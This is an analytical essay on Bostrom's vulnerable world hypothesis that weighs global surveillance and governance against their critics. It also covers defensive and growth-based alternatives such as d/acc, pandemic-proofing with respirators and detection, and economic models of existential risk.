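Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, continuously monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world output. In 2019, when the paper appeared, this was true only if output was adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Monitoring that year's population would have cost about 0.8% of adjusted output, which was more than $130 trillion, but about 1.2% of output at market exchange rates, which was roughly $88 trillion. Output at market rates has since passed $110 trillion,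 so monitoring eight billion people, at about $1.1 trillion a year, would now cost close to 1% even on that measure.

The difference matters little to his argument, since governments already spend more than 2% of world output on their armed forces. He also thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at this price, by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. The uneven burden is a bigger problem, since the system would cost a fifth of the average income in a country where that income is $700. Because one unmonitored country could be enough for disaster, richer countries would have to pay for poorer ones.

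It is harder to say whether anyone could build the system for $140. That is about 1.6 cents an hour to cover the device, transmission, storage, analysis and staff. AI has removed much of the technical doubt about the analysis, since general-purpose models can now describe what a person is doing from video and speech. But false alarms could make the system unmanageable. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, and an officer spent five minutes on each alarm, the world would need about 330,000 full-time officers. With one false alarm per person per day, it would need about 120 million.

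Good cameras are also not enough if the dangerous act looks ordinary. Bostrom says the feasibility of prevention depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the steps are, and whether they differ from behaviour the state wants to allow. A student growing harmless bacteria and a terrorist growing lethal ones may look much the same on video. Even so, he judged in 2019 that a state fully using the technology of the time could plausibly stabilize a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities.

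### Building the capacity before the threat is visible

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the system if work began only once a particular black ball came into view.

Bostrom's main evidence for global governance is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have greatly reduced the risk by giving up most of their weapons. Instead, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Agreements take time to explain, negotiate and put into practice, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, and a state that believes its survival is at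 stake is much harder to satisfy.

Preventive policing might be needed at very short notice. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a biology paper, and a popular blogger soon explaining how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have hours or days to act, while a reliable Panopticon would take many years to build. Suppose it takes ten years, the world gets one year's warning, and each year after that without the system brings a 50% chance of devastation. The chance of avoiding devastation for the remaining nine years is about 0.2%.

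One compromise is to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and is risky even if nobody intends to switch the rest on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its judgement.

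To reduce that risk, Bostrom suggests what he calls structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. Each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. Some techniques already exist. Cryptographers have found ways to identify the phone numbers that appear on several lists without revealing any of the others, so police could look for a phone present at several crime scenes without learning who else was nearby.

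Requiring several parties' permission makes abuse harder, but it also makes a fast response harder. Suppose five parties must agree and each decides independently. If each has a 10% chance of consenting to an abuse, the chance that all five consent is one in 100,000. But if each has a 95% chance of agreeing promptly in a real emergency, the chance that all five do is only 77%. The protection also disappears if one faction gains control of all five. Bostrom suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve one. He adds that even a system that works as intended might inspire other governments to build systems without the safeguards.

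He also argues that starting early might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if a careful project begun in calm times takes the place of a more dangerous one that a frightened government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. Even if starting early raised that risk, he adds, the protection might still be worth it.

### How far Bostrom endorses the remedy

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he does not judge whether the changes would be desirable overall.

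Bostrom warns that despots could use better social control to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. People who believed that everything they said was being recorded might become guarded and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, its rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He also lists possible benefits, including less crime, milder punishments, more trust, fewer wars and lower military spending.

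Bostrom's argument also supports a narrower capacity than general social control. States would need to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. The hypothesis does not require them to enforce everyday laws more strictly or to cooperate on lesser matters, nor does it require the authority to be fully legitimate. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, Bostrom says, it would suffice if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

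In February 2021 the magazine Aeon published a version for general readers, *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe. It leaves out the $140 figure and defines effective global governance as a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making entity. This could be a world government, a dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation, and the essay does not say which is best. Bostrom and van der Merwe grant that none of this "seems very appealing", and they again offer no judgement on the overall balance.

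Many readers nevertheless think Bostrom recommends the Panopticon, partly because of how he presents his argument. In the policy summary at the start of the 2019 paper, he writes that civilization would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general ability to deal with inventions that would let anyone cause mass destruction. He ends the paper by advising people with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes "might be the only way" to stabilize civilization. Both statements are conditional, but a hurried reader could easily miss that.

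### Hanson on hidden costs and extreme cases

Bostrom says little about the disadvantages of his remedies because he considers them well known. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) objected to this in a blog post before the paper appeared in a journal. Scholars have written a vast amount about both the benefits and the problems of stronger government. Bostrom adds to this literature by looking far into the future for unappreciated benefits, and Hanson thinks somebody should look equally hard for unappreciated harms.

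He also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers think it unwise to change the law with only extreme cases in mind, and he suspects that the same is true of policy about the future. For every unlikely disaster that stronger governance could prevent, there may be an unlikely disaster that it could cause, and it may be very hard to weigh one against the other. Existing institutions seem to him especially bad at handling extreme scenarios, and he cites the poor response of policymakers to those involving nanotechnology. (He also doubts that individuals and small groups are becoming more destructive over time.)

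In Bostrom's defence, his subject is extreme by nature. If most of the expected harm from technology comes from rare catastrophes, a policy designed for ordinary cases will miss most of it. But the saying does fit the Panopticon, which would govern everyone's daily life to prevent an event that might never happen. Hanson suggests improving the capacities of governance, so that people can get more of its benefits without the harm.

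### The danger of lasting tyranny

Ten years earlier, the economist Bryan Caplan had examined one such harm in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), published in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He considers how likely it is that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In a passage reproduced on the economics website Econlib (2008), he puts the probability at 5%, but admits that this involves guesswork. He argues there that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for this greater danger.

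He had written on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, people returned to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. A world government with total surveillance might last longer, because it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it and no free countries for its subjects to envy or escape to.

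AI could remove other restraints on rulers. Bostrom notes that if rulers today killed a large part of their own population, they would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy. With an AI police force and robot workers, they might face neither problem. He adds that such rulers might have less reason to kill, because they could hold power without doing so and would have more wealth to share.

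A simple comparison shows what the two sides need to settle. Let v be the probability that the world is vulnerable, s the amount by which the system would reduce the chance of devastation if it is, and t the amount by which the system would raise the chance of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and other costs and benefits cancel out, the system is worth building only if

v × s > t.

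With v at 20% and s at 50 percentage points, the system would be worth building if it added less than 10 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. Nobody has good estimates of any of these numbers.

The outcomes may not be equally bad, either. The ordinary version of the hypothesis counts a catastrophe that kills 15% of humanity, and civilization could recover from that. A tyranny that never ended might permanently ruin humanity's potential, which would make it an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. If such a tyranny were ten times as bad as the devastation, the limit in the example would fall from ten percentage points to one. The ordinary version is therefore a weaker argument for permanent surveillance than it may appear. The stricter version concerns existential risk, which is closer in severity to permanent tyranny.

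Bostrom's strongest answer is that refusing to build a surveillance system does not keep the risk of tyranny at its present level. If surveillance technology will become cheap in any case, his proposal should be compared with the systems that governments would build without safeguards. He sees a much faster trend towards stronger state surveillance than towards effective global governance. That makes safeguards urgent, but it also suggests that states may acquire the surveillance powers he proposes without the global governance that would restrain them.

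### Whether a surveillance state would prevent catastrophes

Some critics argue that a global surveillance state would raise existential risk, so the remedy fails even if reducing that risk is all that matters. A government that believes it must stay in power to keep the world safe has a motive to crush dissent, and governments carried out many of the worst mass killings in history. Such a government also has a motive to hold back inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including protective ones. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, and the Panopticon would connect AI to a record of everybody's life and to an armed police force. A single world government would not abolish war either, since some civil wars have been among the deadliest wars in history.

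These critics add that a government able to solve a problem may not choose to. Many governments could end wasteful farm subsidies but keep them, because the farmers who benefit are better organized than the taxpayers who lose. Special interests might capture a world government even more easily, since it could spread the cost over billions of people. Some of the critics would rely on faster technological progress instead.

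Bostrom accepts that either preventive policing or global governance could in theory make civilization more vulnerable. But critics also have to consider the risk of going without them. If the hypothesis is true, devastation is extremely likely in the default condition. A government with a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe would be a great improvement in a world that otherwise had a 95% chance of one, though it would be a terrible choice in a safe world. People have to choose without knowing which of these worlds they live in.

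It might also be possible to limit strong surveillance to a particularly dangerous period, until better protection arrives. That would help only if the people in charge later gave up their powers, and Bostrom does not explain what would make them do so.

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, starts with generous assumptions about surveillance and relaxes them one by one. In her best case, the system is global, extremely effective, democratically approved and run by good people. Even then, she expects it to discourage unusual ideas and behaviour, and perhaps to weaken trust between people. It would also tempt governments to neglect other defences.

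Without good people in charge, a worldwide real-time surveillance system becomes a tool for tyranny, and it gives malicious people a new reason to seek jobs inside it. If it is less effective than its operators think, innocent people suffer while the authorities prepare less for attacks that get through. Brewer thinks democratic agreement is unlikely, because each person would give up a great deal for protection against an event they will probably never experience. If some countries stay outside the system, attackers can move there. She concludes that, as things stand, such surveillance is not a good idea.

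The drawbacks in her best case seem small compared with the deaths of billions, and people might get used to the tags as they have got used to street cameras. Her stronger point is that the benefits depend on four demanding conditions all being met. If each had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four would hold would be about 6%. The conditions may well be correlated, but a government strong enough to make the system global is not obviously more likely to run it well.

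### The Ye Wenjie effect

The simplest argument for surveillance assumes that a fixed number of people want mass destruction and that the police only have to stop them. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that repression may create more of them. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and she has to join a labour brigade. Later, at a secret military base, she receives a message from another planet that warns humanity to stay silent. By then she despises her own species, so she answers and invites an invasion.

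Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Some people embrace its contempt for life, as the Spanish fascists did with their motto "Long live death", while others lose all sympathy for humanity because of what totalitarianism did to them. He fears a vicious circle in which stronger surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalizes more people, and the greater danger seems to justify more surveillance.

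His main illustration is a novel, and he does not measure the effect. Even in the novel, Ye's chief collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody can yet say how many would-be mass murderers a surveillance state would create.

If surveillance stops 99% of attempts, repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by a hundred to cancel the benefit. If surveillance stops only 30%, a 43% increase would be enough. Repression is therefore most likely to make things worse when surveillance is weak or partial, as it would be in any real system before it reached full strength. But if a single attack could kill billions, even a very good system might not be able to cope with a few extra attackers.

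Bostrom guesses that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, which suggests that its size usually has a modest effect. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with some future weapon. It might take one or thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers only about a third of one tenfold range, which is about 10% of the total if there are three such ranges and 5% if there are six. By the same reasoning, risk would rise only modestly if repression doubled the residual, and deradicalizing people would lower it only modestly.

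Ćirković nevertheless favours trying deradicalization, among other measures, before anyone resorts to a Panopticon. He would also map the possible paths of technology so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He presents both as additions to Bostrom's remedies and grants that an unlucky world might need something like the Panopticon to survive.

### Who would act for humanity

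Other critics focus on who would decide what counts as a threat. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, wants security policy to protect humankind as a whole from dangers of its own making. He warns that treating these dangers as national security issues could make them worse.

In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) welcome the attempt to think about what security means but distrust the idea of a single humanity with a single interest. Powerful groups have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization and have excluded some people from both. Whoever claims to protect humanity gets to decide who belongs to it and which measures are necessary. Hobson and Corry fear this would produce a global security elite that works within the existing international hierarchy and serves "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

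They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat is direct, such as an army gathering at the border, whereas a risk is a condition that might make some future harm possible. Emergency powers can end when a threat does, but a risk may never go away, so the powers used against it can spread through ordinary life and become permanent. To them, Bostrom's hypothesis seems the most dramatic sign so far of where such thinking may lead. Cremer and Kemp similarly argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to existential risk supports "dangerous mitigation strategies", and they want its policy recommendations to become more democratic.

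Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper, but it does not answer Hobson and Corry's main concern, because somebody still has to judge how large the threat is. If the evidence is secret, as it might be with an information hazard, the people who gain power from the emergency may be the only ones who can check whether it is real. Bostrom's remark that a dominant superpower could carry out these measures strengthens Hobson and Corry's case.

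### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's solution, and he suspects there are other solutions. But he also thinks it is worth asking whether anyone could design surveillance that enhances liberty, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people with freedoms at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology.

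He uses "provable" to mean very strongly guaranteed, with mathematical proofs where they apply and strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since no proof can cover the whole of the real world.

Nielsen is hopeful because some existing surveillance has done less harm than he would have predicted. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen. Yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to him to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He does not offer them as a model, and he acknowledges that abuses happen. He wants to understand why there have not been more, and whether good design could prevent those that remain.

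Past surveillance systems usually served the regime that built them. Few had much outside oversight or effective competition, or divided the work among people with different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because designers have not yet tried some fairly obvious improvements. He points to the messaging app Signal as an example of what can happen when the people in charge put users first.

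He proposes the idea partly as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks works only if good actors build the most powerful systems. He says surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing, and more naturally preventive.

The monopoly also makes the proposal risky. A company that abuses its data may lose customers and has no army, but a single authority that could stop anyone on Earth from building a weapon would have no comparable check unless its designers built one in. Nielsen suggests outside oversight, competition and divided control, which could provide that check but conflict with the monopoly he counts as an advantage. He does not say how to combine these checks with a monopoly, and leaves the design to later work.

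## The case that defence and growth can keep pace with destruction

If protective inventions reliably keep up with destructive ones, nobody will need a High-tech Panopticon. The writers who hope for this accept that technology can do harm, but they think the danger of an invention depends on what else people have when it arrives, and that a wealthy and inventive world has many ways to protect itself.

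### An urn in which the balls change colour

Some readers of Bostrom's paper have suggested changing his urn model so that drawing a protective technology makes the technologies still in the urn less dangerous. They give the example of medicine, where a century of advances has lowered the risk of a human-caused pandemic.

In the plain urn, the chance of avoiding a black ball falls towards zero as people keep drawing. Under the amendment, suppose the first ball has a 2% chance of being black and each draw cuts the chance for the next ball by a twentieth, to 1.9%, then to about 1.8%, and so on. The chance of never drawing a black ball is then about 67%. So civilization can survive endless invention, but only if the danger shrinks fast enough.

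Some critics of the surveillance state argue that progress should be both fast and wide, with many people inventing at once. They assume that every black ball has at least one antidote, a technology powerful and cheap enough to neutralize it. For example, the antidote to a virus that costs $5 per infection might be a vaccine that costs $1 a dose.

The argument for wide progress is clearest in an urn that holds only one black ball and its antidote. Drawing one ball at a time gives a 50% chance of getting the black ball first, while drawing both together always provides the antidote in time. The benefit shrinks quickly in a bigger urn. If a hundred balls include one such pair and people draw ten at a time, the chance that the antidote comes no later than the black ball is about 55%, barely better than the 50% chance when drawing them singly.

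Speed may matter more, since doubling the pace of all invention halves the time needed to invent an antidote. But an antidote doesn't protect people until it is distributed. If research takes ten years and distribution takes three, doubling the pace of research shortens the wait for protection from thirteen years to eight. An attacker may also need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while many defences have to work everywhere all the time.

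The whole argument depends on the assumption that antidotes exist. The critics think they almost certainly do, because harmless inventions far outnumber black balls. That is weak evidence, since a hundred million useful inventions are no help against a nuclear explosion if none of them can contain one. Against easy nukes, the critics suggest explosion-resistant buildings, or a population spread so thinly that no bomb kills many people. Spreading out that thinly would mean giving up cities, which people also do in the version of the scenario that Bostrom calls optimistic.

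### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen calls the optimistic position the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He offers this as a rough converse of the vulnerable world hypothesis, with a range of positions in between. Both hypotheses could be true, because Nielsen's definition concerns the end of civilization, while Bostrom's includes disasters that kill 15% of humanity. A technology might make a disaster of that size extremely likely while the end of civilization remained extremely unlikely.

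The best argument for a friendly world in Nielsen's notes is that no technology is destructive purely by itself. Fire, for example, is much easier to deal with in a society that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and fire laws. The danger therefore depends on which sets of technologies a civilization passes through, and whether any of them makes catastrophe almost inevitable.

Nielsen is not confident that the world is friendly. For most of his life he took this for granted, and thought society should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded petrol. He now thinks the last hundred years of science should make people seriously consider that the world may not be friendly. Humanity's long survival before then is poor evidence that it is, since for most of history people found even medium-scale destruction extremely difficult.

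### Defence without a central guardian

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out a programme based on the hope for better defences. He calls it d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He describes it as close to differential development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

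Buterin argues that good defences reduce the need for control. Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Similarly, the faster people can make vaccines, the less a government has to pursue individuals who spread a disease. He admits that this does not work in every domain, since nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

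In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag and objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples come from Covid. He says research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge the virus was airborne, and coercive rules caused a political backlash. The first example is still disputed, but the other two show that a central authority can make serious mistakes in an emergency.

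He also rejects a general slowdown. He argues that delay does harm and that, outside a totalitarian world, a slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats most will get ahead. He counts the control of nuclear weapons as a success so far, but does not expect such restraint to work forever.

This reply is a strong criticism of the Panopticon, but it does not show that good defences are available against every weapon. Buterin himself writes that a world that favours attackers faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector taking power permanently. His optimism also draws on problems such as smog and ozone depletion, which one generation of technology caused and people deliberately fixed with the next. Those problems did their damage over decades, whereas a technology that killed most people within a month would leave no time to develop the next version.

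### A world immune to pandemics

The most detailed case for adequate protection concerns disease. Carl Shulman argues in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) that cheap genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilization and robots could eventually let people contain any new pandemic or biological attack immediately. Nobody would have to identify the attacker or know in advance which pathogen to expect. A virus that would be a black ball today might then do limited harm, even if the world remained in the semi-anarchic default condition.

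Shulman prefers these measures, such as better air filters, partly because they give attackers little help. If a line of research has a 60% chance of doing some amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is only a fifth of the good it might do. Vaccine research can do harm because people who study every possible attack also produce information about attacks that work.

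*The Four Pillars*, a plan for biodefence with targets for the end of 2027, starts from similar reasoning. Preparing a separate medicine for each known threat will not stop a determined enemy. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and to engineer plague that resisted more than fifteen kinds of antibiotic. But any pathogen has to enter a body before it can do harm, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which gives people a chance to detect it. Snyder-Beattie and Alley add that attackers cannot easily engineer a pathogen to get past a physical barrier, whereas they might engineer one to get past a drug or vaccine.

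Protective equipment is the most developed of these defences, because manufacturers already sell it. The lungs are the weakest point, so the plan concentrates on masks. A protection factor of 100 means that the wearer breathes in one particle for every hundred in the surrounding air. *The Four Pillars* gives these figures:

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
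| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable half-face respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

The plan favours reusable half-face respirators, which last more than ten years in storage and can work for six months on one set of filters. Studies suggest that the United States could keep power, water and hospitals running if 12 to 45 million workers had protection and everyone else stayed at home. The goal is to stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. That is below the usual price range, so the plan depends on cheaper production. Some manufacturers outside the United States already claim to make them for less than $5.

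If two people who meet both wear respirators that cut the pathogen in incoming and outgoing air by a factor of 100, the combined reduction is 10,000-fold. This might be enough to stop even the worst airborne disease from passing between them. But people who live together also eat and sleep near each other without respirators. Suppose each infected person would normally infect ten others, and a fifth of those infections happen when nobody is wearing a respirator. Even perfect respirators would then leave two new infections per case, and the epidemic would keep growing.

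People therefore also need clean indoor air. Shulman compares ordinary buildings with laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level, which cost about $700 to $1,200 per square foot, close to the price of housing in San Francisco when he wrote. He guesses that some rich countries could give their people similar protection if they had years of warning and were willing to spend on the scale of the Second World War. He does not expect them to build it to guard against a speculative risk unless they first become much richer.

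*The Four Pillars* explores cheaper ways to clean the air, including filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light (far-UVC) and a vapour called triethylene glycol. The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floorspace. The aim is to use $5–10 million a year to produce a guide that would let ordinary people convert a building within two weeks and cut airborne germs by 99.9% to 99.999%. That result is much less certain than the equipment, since researchers still have to find out whether the household methods work. The existing shelters in Finland and Switzerland that could keep out germs would hold only about 0.2% of humanity.

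Early detection relies mainly on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can find unknown organisms. Researchers are already piloting it. The hardest case is what *Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics* calls a stealth pandemic, which spreads with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later. *The Four Pillars* sets a goal of recognizing any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have caught it, for less than $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, a month is ten doublings, so the alarm has to come by the time about 0.1% of people, or eight million, have caught the disease.

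Detection also has to lead to action. Shulman cites the Italian town of Vò, where officials tested everybody for Covid and found that 3% were infected. Ten days later the figure was 0.3%, and it then fell to zero. This would be harder to do across a whole country. Shulman thinks many countries will probably have enough sequencing capacity by 2050, but he notes that compliance with Covid testing and isolation varied greatly.

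Vaccines are slower than the other defences. The first Covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and Buterin would like vaccines to be available around the world within a month of an outbreak's start. *The Four Pillars* treats masks, clean buildings and detection as ways to keep society working until medicines are available, and leaves open whether medicine could defeat every possible weapon.

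There is a good case that these measures together make protection against airborne human diseases feasible and, by the standards of military budgets, cheap. The case is weaker for protection against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. They might survive in soil and kill plants and animals as well as people. Respirators don't protect crops, and Shulman expects sealed buildings to cost much more if they have to include farms.

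### Why a richer world might buy more safety

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have built a formal model of the idea that growth pays for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask how faster technological progress affects the chance that civilization ever suffers an existential catastrophe. They start with a hazard rate δ, the yearly risk of catastrophe, which depends only on the level of technology A. The chance of surviving indefinitely is

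exp(−∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA).

The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator, so a civilization that moves twice as fast along the same path spends half as long at each dangerous level and faces half the total risk. If the total at normal speed is 1, doubling the speed raises the chance of survival from 37% to 61%. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain on that path, so a temporary burst of progress cannot make catastrophe more probable, though it can make it happen sooner.

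Stopping does not help in this model, because a civilization that stops keeps the dangers it already has. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would then have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

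So far the model gives no reason why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let society trade consumption for safety. Technology level A sets the most that people could consume, and x is the fraction that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, through bans on risky production or through services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β,

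where δ̄ sets the overall level of risk, α measures how fast technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it.

With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people change nothing else. If they also halved x, their consumption would stay at its original level and the doubled hazard would be divided by four, leaving half the original risk.

People have more reason to make this choice as they grow richer, because each extra dollar adds less to their welfare while the life that a catastrophe would end becomes more valuable. It can make sense for a poor society to accept a risky technology that provides food, but a rich society already has the food and has more to lose. If the value of extra consumption falls steeply enough, the best policy lets risk rise at first and then brings it down towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve,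 and some have used the same reasoning to explain why pollution can rise and then fall as countries develop.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that standard economic models with ordinary assumptions produce a similar "pivot to safety" and seem consistent with data. However, there are no data on how societies respond to existential catastrophes, because no such catastrophe has happened.

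In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may well be high. Below that rate, people do not have to choose between prosperity and survival.

### When safety spending cannot keep up

The formula also shows when this optimism fails. If people hold consumption constant at C, the fraction x equals C/A, and the hazard becomes

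δ = δ̄ C^β A^(α−β).

If β is greater than α, the hazard falls as technology advances. If α is greater, the hazard rises even when people devote all the gains from growth to safety, and they could stop the rise only by becoming poorer every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater. In an earlier version, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, catastrophe may similarly be impossible to avert if a larger economy raises risk strongly and the returns to research diminish quickly.

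A black ball with no feasible protection would be worse still. It would leave a constant yearly risk that no safety spending could remove, and even a small constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period. The optimistic result holds only where spending can reduce the risk towards zero, so it is not evidence that no such black ball exists.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner count bans as safety measures, so the rich society in their model might survive by forbidding a technology and policing the ban rather than by defending itself against it. That would be a form of the stabilization Bostrom describes, funded by economic growth. The model also covers only extinction or an equally permanent loss, so a society could survive in it and still suffer a disaster that killed 15% of humanity.

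Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is fatal. Suppose the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety index that improves on a fixed schedule, as (1 + t)^−2. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, total risk is 2 and civilization has a 14% chance of surviving. If technology speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5 while safety stays on the same schedule, total risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. General progress therefore cannot replace differential development unless protective progress speeds up too.

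Some risks come from the act of discovery rather than from having the technology afterwards. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner doesn't change the total. But haste might make experiments more dangerous. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth then raises this part of the risk. For example, if the yearly hazard rises with the square of the number of experiments a year, doing the same experiments in half the time doubles the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find that some growth is safer than none as long as existing technology carries any risk.

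The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper Harris (2023) outlines in *Summary*, objected that an earlier version of the model blamed consumption for dangers that come from technology. The 2024 version makes the hazard depend directly on technology. Thorstad's broader complaint, which is harder to answer, is that people have mostly asserted without a strong defence that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will give way to lasting safety.

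Shulman is optimistic about pandemics but has a different objection, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He says the model treats safety policy as though the whole world decided collectively how much risk to accept. In the default condition, by definition, the world has no reliable way to do that. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could stop people from reaching the safe part of the curve.

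### Who pays for protection

Even a single government may spend too little. Suppose that a $500 million stockpile of respirators lowered the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million Americans by just one in ten thousand. It would save 10,000 lives in expectation, at $50,000 each. US regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million, so the stockpile would be worth more than 200 times its cost. The plan's targets have still not been met, which suggests that rich countries do not automatically buy protection, even when it is cheap.

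The problem is worse when the benefit crosses borders. If everyone gains equally, a country with 4% of the world's population that pays for early detection receives only about 4% of the benefit, and other countries can wait for it to pay. Shulman expects governments to spend more as biological risks become more visible. That helps against a danger that grows gradually, but a first attack could come before governments saw a reason to prepare.

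Buterin accepts that his approach makes funding harder, because avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary ways to make money. He has worked on quadratic funding, which is meant to let a community decide which public goods to fund. Critics say it becomes a popularity contest in which useful but obscure projects get nothing. In his newer scheme, jurors compare pairs of projects, and AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others. These methods might improve how people divide a budget for defence, but they don't provide the money for it.

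### Complexity as a source of danger

Growth may also create a danger that nobody intends. Manheim (2020), in *The fragile world hypothesis*, argues that a certain kind of complexity makes civilization fragile, and that this fragility could be inevitable. If technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on may become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause total collapse is almost certain. He regards such a world as one kind of vulnerable world. Collapse could happen there without a terrorist or a single black ball, so better defences against attackers would not remove the danger.

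Suppose a society depends on 1,000 separate suppliers, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all keep working is 37%. If each has an equally reliable, independent backup, the chance that every service continues is 99.9%. A complex society with spare capacity can therefore be very robust. But companies save money by removing spare capacity, and a war or a solar storm could knock out a supplier and its backup together.

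Some of the optimists' own proposals would help here. Buterin notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blast or initial radiation, so he wants tools that let people live comfortably without long international supply chains. Other defences would add to the complexity. A city that depends on constant sequencing and filtered air has more equipment to maintain, and it would lose those defences if the electricity failed.

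### Defence in every domain

An optimist might reply that civilization does not need a strong defence everywhere, because defenders can make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, for example, but it is not clear that they made war as a whole easier for attackers. Compensating in this way works against an enemy who wants to conquer territory or make money, since such an enemy has to overcome the defender's whole system, but not against the apocalyptic residual, who only need to find one weakness. Secure software, for example, would not stop them from releasing a virus that spreads between people.

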